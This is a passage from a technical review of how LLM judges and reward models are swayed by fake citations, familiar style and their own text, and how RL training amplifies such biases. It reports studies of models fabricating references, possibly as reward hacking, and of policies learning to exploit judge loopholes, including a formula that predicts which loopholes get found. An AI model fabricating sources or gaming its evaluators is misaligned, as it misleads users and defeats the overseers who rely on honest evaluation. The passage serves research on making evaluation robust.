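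Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges scored on the same pairs before the rewriting, so these figures do not directly measure how much the rewriting lowered their scores. On a second test built from the same question set, in which the wrong answer sounded certain and the correct one sounded doubtful, the three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. They could evidently identify most of the correct answers, so the scholarly presentation probably caused most of the errors in the first test, though the rewriting may also have made some correct answers worse. A confident tone affected these judges far less than it affected the reward models in the previous section, but references still misled them.

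A warning about authority cues raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict afterwards helped less. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, the warning corrected 62 and the self-criticism corrected 28. In its self-criticism, the judge typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

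The citations in this test always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected anything with a citation would score 100%. The warning may therefore help less with ordinary answers than it did here, since some ordinary answers are correct and cite good sources.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, separately varied whether a claim was true and whether its citation was real. Seven models responded to claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and another model graded their responses against the correct labels. Adding a fake citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, error rates fell for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rose by up to 4.6 points for three others, and hardly changed for DeepSeek V3.2.

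Some models made fewer errors on false claims when shown the fake citation, apparently because it made them more suspicious of all claims. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32.1% to 47.1% on true claims and fell from 17.0% to 10.5% on false ones. If those errors were denials of true claims and acceptances of false ones, its threshold for accepting a claim (c) rose from about 0.25 to 0.59, while its discriminability (d′) slipped from 1.42 to 1.33. Explanations lowered the JUPE judges' thresholds instead, but those judges also became no better at telling true claims from false ones.

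Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the models were not simply detecting fakes. The marker may have caused part of the effect by treating responses that questioned the fake source as denials of the true claim.

The prestige of the cited journal and the author's name made almost no difference in this experiment. Claims of expertise have had mixed effects. When Hwang and colleagues added appeals to authority to incorrect mathematics, scores rose only slightly. In *The Silent Judge*, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to an "expert" label on answers to Reddit questions than to any other label for an answer's author.

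### What judges notice in a reference list

The experiments described so far used short claims or inserted references. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight judges on long scientific answers that already contained references. The judges could not open the sources. In each of 169 pairs of answers, the researchers damaged one answer's reference list and left its text unchanged.

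Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the references' web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was statistically significant for two of the four judges. A reader who clicked the links would notice the swap immediately, but the titles and years still look normal on the page.

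Every judge also penalised incorrect past years more than future years, although anyone can tell without looking it up that a paper from the future cannot exist. The judges were sensitive to the reference list, but they do not seem to have checked whether each entry could be real.

### Do models learn to invent references?

If evaluators reward references without checking them, training might teach a policy to invent them. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this with 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medical research.

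The main analysis compared 12 open-weight models from three families. Each family had a base model, trained only to continue text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training. Every model answered each question under several prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked for at least two citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

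| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The interaction, which is the difference between the two changes, is 47.8 points. A longer answer has room for more citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. With that prompt, the post-trained models' rate was about 45%, 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations.

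The base models rarely cited anything, so their low figures do not show that they were careful. One gave citations in only 5% of its answers. When Naboulsi added three more models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B behaved like a post-trained model, with its observed rate rising from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. The interaction fell to 41.5 points but remained large. Its size also depends on how one corrects for errors in the citation checks. Under Naboulsi's preregistered procedure, it was 33.5 points for the original 12 models.

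Fabrication rose steeply with post-training on all kinds of question, but no more steeply on those whose real source was obscure. Naboulsi had expected the largest increase on these questions, because a model can't easily recall the source and inventing one would help it most. The odds ratio for the extra rise per training stage was 1.09 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), but this 12-model comparison had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models the chance was 83%, and the estimate was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

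Most of the rise had also occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Preference optimisation came later and added less. This weakens the case that a reward for references caused the behaviour, although whoever selected the example answers may have favoured ones with references.

Naboulsi next tested what a naive evaluator would reward. A simple preference model was given four surface features of an answer's citations: how many there were, how well they followed the usual format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It had no information on whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs from a model family that was not in its training data. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure was 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The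 model's preference therefore depended almost entirely on the number of citations rather than on how scholarly they looked.

Preference data could teach a reward model to favor answers with more citations, whether or not the citations are relevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' choices between search-assisted models and found that supporting citations and irrelevant ones had almost the same positive association with users' preferences (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). But the researchers who rated the scientific answers in Hou and colleagues' larger dataset could open the sources, and they tended to prefer fewer citations. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only judge in that study trained specifically as a reward model, had a stronger preference for fewer citations. When the difference between an answer's citation count and its competitor's rose by one standard deviation, the answer's chance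 of winning fell by 12.8 points. So a reward model could plausibly favor sheer quantity, but not all reward models do.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, which could explain the fake citations instead, because a model that tries to comply with a request for sources will invent some if it cannot look them up. An experiment would have to change the reward during training to separate the two explanations.

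### Can a judge tell whether a source exists?

A judge could in principle use a search engine to catch fake references, but models with online search did poorly at this in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid and half invalid, and asked for a verdict on each. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 38% accuracy, when guessing would have given 50%. ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but it called 94 of the 100 references invalid.

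On average, the models correctly identified 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones. If they gave the opposite verdict on all the others, they accepted 54% of the invalid references and only 30% of the valid ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.6. In the programming case, a reference that passed such a check would lower the probability that the answer was correct from 0.30 to 0.19.

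A model that guessed would score below 40% about once in 50 attempts, but eight of the 13 models did so, which bad luck can't explain. The references may have been misleading. Xu and colleagues describe an incorrect reference that had collected 220 citations on Google Scholar, so a search would seem to confirm it. And if the valid references were ones that an automatic checker had flagged and people had later cleared, they would have been unusually hard to find. The result shows that a model with search can fail badly on difficult cases, but it is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy on typical ones. Human checks are also incomplete, since 77% of the reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey did not inspect references thoroughly.

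Naboulsi's pipeline did better. It looked up each citation in several databases, then passed those it could not confirm to a judge that could search the web and open pages. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had checked by hand, the databases alone were right 46% of the time and the full pipeline 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because 44 of the 50 citations were real and calling all of them real would have scored 88%.

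On a second sample of 150, which contained more fabrications, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations. Its weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. With k = 0.78, the formula above gives a surviving reference a posterior of 0.66. Accounting for real references that the pipeline wrongly flags lowers this somewhat, but it is still enough for approval.

When the judge overruled the databases and classified a citation as real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it classified a citation as fabricated, it was right 48 times out of 60. The databases' confirmations, which the judge had not reviewed, were right only 12 times out of 20. All these figures are based on one person's labels.

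The judge's verdicts also shifted partway through the study. The share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there even after the judge went back to searching as much as before, although the mix of citations had barely changed. In training, a shift like this would change the reward for the same behaviour.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A policy that learns to cite only real pages may still misrepresent them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search and then retrieved the pages they cited. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked, and an AI judge found at least 80% of the pages relevant to the claim. But it found that only 39% to 77% of the claims matched what the page said. (It counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true figures may be higher.)

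Letting GPT-5.4 search more made its citations less reliable. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. A judge that checked only whether each page existed and was on topic would have missed this decline.

A training reward can score separately whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research agents, first computes the share of cited identifiers that match an entry in a stored set of passages. Because this is an exact lookup, persuasive wording cannot change the result. An AI judge then rates whether the cited passages support each claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The support score still depends on the judge's opinion, and therefore on its threshold for support.

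Those thresholds vary widely. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The last two columns apply the formulas from the JUPE experiment to their results.

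| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | −0.59 | 1.38 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% | +0.70 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | +0.75 | 1.30 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | +1.14 | 1.23 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | +1.28 | 1.21 |

The checkers are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but some require much more support than others. If used to train a policy, AttrScore-3B would reward nearly half of the policy's unsupported citations, while DeBERTa would reject three-quarters of its supported ones and so provide little incentive to cite accurately.

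The checkers also often flagged different citations as bad. Among the three that give graded scores, when one flagged a citation, another flagged it only 27% to 30% of the time.

### When the judge trusts a record

A source can exist and support the claim but be out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents and sometimes replaces. Each question was about which document specified a technology on a given date, and the wrong answers cited a document that a newer one had already replaced. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and, in most conditions, a line from a record of replacements.

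When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 wrong answers. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding wrong answers each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
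|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but the judges still missed most of the errors, so they were treating a missing entry as evidence that the document was current. Some of them had noticed the conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report it, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other three rarely or never did.

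When the researchers called the record an unverified note or warned that it had gaps, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had missed with the incomplete record, but the false alarms also returned. Of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 when it saw only the texts, none when it also had the incomplete record, and 8 again after the warning. The judges seem to have either trusted the record or ignored it, rather than weighing it against the texts. The differences between the judges are uncertain because the test used only 24 errors from one collection of documents, but all four also caught fewer errors when the researchers deleted a different half of the record.

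## Preference for text like the judge's own

Some Senders can match the judge's own writing style much more easily than others, whereas any Sender can adopt a confident tone or add references. Language models that act as judges often rate their own answers above other models' answers, even when the prompt does not say which model wrote each answer. This counts as self-preference only if the judge rates its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants.

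There are four main explanations for the pattern:

- The judge recognises its own text and favours it for that reason.
- The judge favours text that it finds predictable, and its own text is usually very predictable to it.
- Language models share a taste for the way language models write, so the judge likes its own text no more than it likes another model's.
- The judge's own answers are better.

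If either of the last two were the whole explanation, there would be no self-preference in the strict sense.

### An invented example

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 100 pairs, and a reliable check shows that its own answer is better in 60 and worse in 40. The judge picks its own answer in 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40. It therefore picks its own answer 70 times when it should have picked it 60 times.

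This looks like self-preference, but the 16 errors could have another cause. The judge gave the worse answer to all 40 questions, so it probably finds them hard and may misjudge anyone's answers to them. We can test this by replacing the judge's answer in each of the 40 pairs with an equally good answer from a third model, which would also be worse than the rival's.

| Third model's worse answer picked | Judge's own worse answer picked | Excess for its own, in points | Ratio |
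|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 | −10 | 0.8 |

Only the second row shows self-preference. In the third row, the judge is harder on itself than on the third model.

### Where the recognition and predictability accounts come from

The recognition account comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each pair included a summary by the model being tested, which was asked either which summary was better or which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

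Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove that recognition causes the preference. As a control, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models followed the same trend. That result is consistent with the recognition account, but also with a common cause, such as a tendency to pick the more fluent summary whether the model is asked which one it wrote or which one is better.

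The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary had its own name on it. The labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2. So a label can change a verdict, but this does not show that a judge identifies the author when there is no label. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost always denied having written it, even when it had.

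A more recent result is harder to explain by judges recognizing their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Showing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8%, when it should have strengthened the bias if recognition were the cause.

The predictability account comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity:

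perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

The first test compared judges with people on pairs of chatbot responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. It probably overstates GPT-4's bias toward its own responses, because people preferred those responses in 88% of the pairs. Some of the votes in the remaining 12% are likely to be odd individual choices that a fair judge would also disagree with.

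Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity in six older open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four chose a text about as often whether or not they had written it. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available.

### Testing both accounts with checkable criteria

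In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested two possible causes of the bias. If predictability is the cause, the bias should disappear when the judge's own text is no more predictable than the text it is compared with, whereas if recognition is the cause, the bias should be strongest when the judge recognises its own text. Twelve models answered questions and then judged all the answers against pass-or-fail criteria. The criteria for the coding questions were unit tests, so running the code showed which verdicts were wrong.

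Their measure is the ratio from the invented example, applied to failed criteria:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the coding results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
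| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

The ratio can be misleading when a judge makes few errors on other models' work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick but a smaller gap, 13 points compared with 20. GPT-5 has the highest ratio and the largest gap.

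GPT-5 was also the best coder, and a good coder's failures may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with each of three other strong models, using only tests that both models in the pair had failed. The ratios were still between 5 and 12, though with wide intervals.

A judge may also favor its own code without recognizing it, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it the same way when grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistake themselves, and so overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

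The results were mixed on medical conversations, where a majority vote of five models replaced the unit tests. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5 and Maverick's was 0.7. GPT-5 still gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, which could change the order of leading models on a benchmark.

To test whether predictability explains the bias, Pombal and colleagues divided the texts read by each of nine open-weight judges into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions such as "no commas". Predictability therefore does not seem to explain the bias on code, and the other two tasks showed little bias in this quarter. The comparison controls only roughly for predictability, since a judge's own text may still be the most predictable within its quarter. The other quarters contained too little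 of the judges' own text to be informative.

They then asked the same judges whether they had written each text.

| Task | Ratio when the judge recognised its text | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Simple instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The difference is large for code, where judges were stricter with failures of their own that they didn't recognise than with other models' failures. The difference for simple instructions could be due to chance. The code results look like good evidence that recognising a text as their own affects judges' decisions, unless judges claim a text because they already think it is good.

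### Recognition or a judgement of quality?

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models often claim text they rate as good as their own work. The researchers showed models two texts and asked either which one the model had written or which was better. How often a model identified its own text was closely related to how often it preferred that text, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.61 to 0.89, depending on the task. Models nearly always identified their own text when the other author was much weaker, but they did worse than chance when the other author was stronger, because they claimed the better text.

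A judge that overrates a piece of faulty code would be more likely both to label it as its own and to pass it. This could produce the pattern in the coding results even if the judge did not recognize its own code.

Quality is only part of the explanation, however. When the two models that wrote the texts had equal ratings on a leaderboard based on human votes, 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above chance, and for 17 of them the whole confidence interval was above chance. Simple features such as length may explain some of the rest. According to *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of how models attribute code, earlier work found that Llama 3 8B largely lost its ability to tell its own text from other models' when the texts were the same length.

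St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text and used them to rank answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of conversational responses, gpt-oss-20b ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3 30B 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

After gpt-oss-20b was trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Its preference shifted toward whichever text it had learned to claim. This supports a causal link between claiming text and preferring it, but the training may have just taught the model to pick a certain style whenever it compares two texts. The effect was largest when the training format most resembled the judging task.

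Editing a model's activations could provide a cleaner test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed self-recognition in seven models and modes by editing a few directions in each layer. If judges prefer their own text because they recognize it, a judge edited this way should also lose that preference.

### Comparing the judge with itself on a third model's answers

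*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), is the strongest challenge to earlier measurements. The team applied the check from the invented example to four earlier experimental designs, covering 37,448 comparisons. For each question where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they found a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They then subtracted the probability that the judge picked the third model's answer from the probability that it picked its own.

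| Judge and task | Own worse answer picked | Excess over a third model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, academic questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
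| Llama 3.3 70B, academic questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |

On average, the third model's answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The result for GPT-4 is especially hard to reconcile with the recognition account because it comes from one of the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used. On both sets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to pick a worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's.

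Judges differed widely around this average, which is the mean reduction over the 50 results other than the news summaries. It includes reductions of more than 100% for judges that were harder on themselves. If those counted as 100%, the mean would be about 85%. Several large models still had an excess of around 20 points, so the problem matters for a developer who uses one of them as a judge.

The comparison also has a weakness, because one of the two answers may be worse than the other even though both are worse than the rival's. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only third-model answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. This also makes shared mistakes a less likely explanation for the remaining bias. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse, and they may have biases of their own.

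Their result for Qwen 2.5 0.5B helps explain a disagreement about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the rate three strong models gave them. On this measure, Qwen 2.5 0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and the 14B version only 2.1. But a judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, even against a much better one, so it looks heavily biased. When its own answer was worse, Qwen 2.5 0.5B still picked it 49.8% of the time, and it did the same with other models' worse answers, as a guessing judge would.

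### A taste that models share

Žatuchin challenges self-preference in a different way. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five models chose between descriptions by a person and by a model. The descriptions were of products, research papers and films, and the same five models had written the model versions. Žatuchin fitted

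share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (if writer = chooser).

The writer effect measures how much all the models favor one model's text, and the chooser effect measures how much one model favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, is how much more a model favors its own text than these two effects predict.

The premium γ was 1.9 percentage points across 21,828 choices, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether this could be due to chance, Žatuchin reassigned the choosers' identities in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. But the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

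The experiment would have had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one below about 3. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and every choice was between a model's text and a person's. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

The other studies that Žatuchin reviews suggest a small effect that varies between judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when strong judges preferred their own answers on checkable tasks, those answers were mostly right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared on three of four criteria after controls for quality and strictness, although the label "self" could still change scores. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of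 equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it.

AI judges often favor text from models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Žatuchin reports in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that models from the judge's family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points even when judges were kept from scoring their own text.

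Style seems to account for part of this bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. The rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality between the answers, which would make a weak judge look less biased.

### Familiar style as a persuasive signal

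A familiar style raises an answer's score without showing whether the answer is correct. In the second row of the invented example, the judge picks the worse answer 40% of the time when the judge wrote it and 25% of the time when the third model did. These are odds of 2/3 and 1/3, so familiarity doubles the odds. In the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling the odds adds ln 2, or about 0.7 points, to an answer's score. An answer with that bonus would win two-thirds of its comparisons with an equally good answer without it.

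Style can be evidence of accuracy when a judge compares several models, because it may indicate which model wrote an answer, and some models are more accurate than others. But when a single policy is being trained, it produces both the right and the wrong answers. If both have the same familiar style, the likelihood ratio for that style is 1, and a Bayesian judge would ignore it.

A Sender needs good code to produce a favourable test log, but it can write in a style familiar to the judge even if its code is bad. How easily it can write in that style depends on its relationship to the judge, so a judge that penalised unfamiliar styles would penalise unrelated Senders whether their answers were good or bad.

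The Senders that can most easily benefit from this preference are the judge's own model, its relatives and models trained on their output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average score for this bias was 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the judge, 8.9% when it came from a model in the judge's series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. An unrelated Sender could also benefit by asking the judge's model to rewrite its answers. Reward models can have similar preferences even if they don't generate text, since Fein and colleagues found them sensitive to the style of particular language models.

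### Changing the judge's activations

Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedges by removing a direction from their activations. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a direction to the activations of a judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which was better. The researchers subtracted the average activations for biased verdicts from those for unbiased ones. They then added a scaled copy of the difference, called a steering vector, to the judge's activations as it compared new pairs. They also tried finding a vector by numerical optimisation, and fine-tuning the judge on preferred and rejected verdicts.

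The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed. The steering results use vectors built without telling the judge who wrote each summary. An ideal method would reverse every verdict in the first column and none in the other two.

| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose the other | Rightly chose its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged steering vector | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Optimised steering vector | 97% | 50% | 47% |
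| Fine-tuning | 49% | 8% | 11% |

Both vectors corrected nearly all the unjustified choices, while a prompt that reminded the judge of the bias corrected none. But the averaged vector also reversed most of the justified choices, so it mainly made the judge reject its own text.

In the invented example, the judge starts with 78 correct verdicts, 54 where its own answer was better and 24 where the rival's was. At the rates in the table, the averaged vector would correct about 16 wrong verdicts and make about 53 correct ones wrong, leaving 41 correct. Even if it also corrected all 6 cases in which the judge had wrongly rejected its own answer, the total would be 47. Fine-tuning would correct about 8 verdicts and make about 8 wrong, leaving the total at 78 before any gain from those 6 cases.

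## When a model is trained against its judge

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose a feature, such as a hedge or a fake reference, and measured how it changed a judge's verdict. During training, the features that high-scoring answers share become more frequent without anyone choosing them.

### The order of moves

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the Sender moves first and the Receiver responds. Training reverses this order, because the developer fixes the rule used by the evaluator (the Receiver) and the policy (the Sender) then adapts to it. The evaluator can't respond, so its only protection is a rule designed with that adaptation in mind.

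Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, shows how a policy adapts to its judge. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The policy need not intend to mislead the judge, because the algorithm reinforces an answer that fools the judge in the same way as one that deserves its score.

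The policy also makes far more attempts than a person could. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training ran for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the judge in the longest run scored at least 1.2 million answers.

### How a small bonus grows

Developers often penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

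average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures drift as the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. The weight β (unrelated to the β in Grether's formula) sets how much drift costs.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The quantity r − β ln(π/π_ref) must therefore be the same for every answer to a given question. Solving for π gives the standard result, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives in this form:

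π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a reward model adds half a point to the score of answers in a certain style, such as those with more citations. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer in that style wins only 62% of its comparisons with otherwise equal answers. But training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the style by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If 1% of the starting model's answers have the style, the odds rise from 1/99 to 148/99, so about 60% of the trained policy's answers have it, other things equal.

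| β | Odds of the style multiplied by | Share of answers with the style (1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty has an effect at β = 0.1. Using the style in every answer instead of 60% of them would raise the average reward by another 0.2 points but the penalty by 0.25.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. In the example, one comparison favours the style by odds of 1.65 to 1. With β = 0.1, training has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, since 1.65 to the tenth power is about 148.

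By the same formula, training can turn the Sender in the programming case into one that justifies nearly everything. Suppose the starting model justifies 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, as in the earlier training data, and the reward model adds 2.8 points for a strong justification. Even with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a strong justification by 16.

The effect on accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed across questions. If the policy always gets the same 30% of questions right and the rest wrong, accuracy stays at 30%. Training raises the share of answers with strong justifications to 98% for correct answers and 80% for wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of a strong justification falls from 4 to about 1.2. If the policy instead answers each question correctly in 30% of its attempts, training also selects correct answers, because they come with strong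 justifications more often, and accuracy rises to 58%. Training against a flawed reward model can thus improve a policy on questions it sometimes answers correctly, but on questions the policy always gets wrong, training only makes the wrong answers more persuasive.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general version of this. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential weight on the reward across the starting model's outputs.

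### Which weaknesses a policy finds

The formula describes the end point of training, but a real run stops after a limited number of steps and can reinforce only what the policy happens to write. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether these limits make it possible to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes mark as correct.

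Their predictor, exposure, is the number of rewards a pattern can expect in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts.

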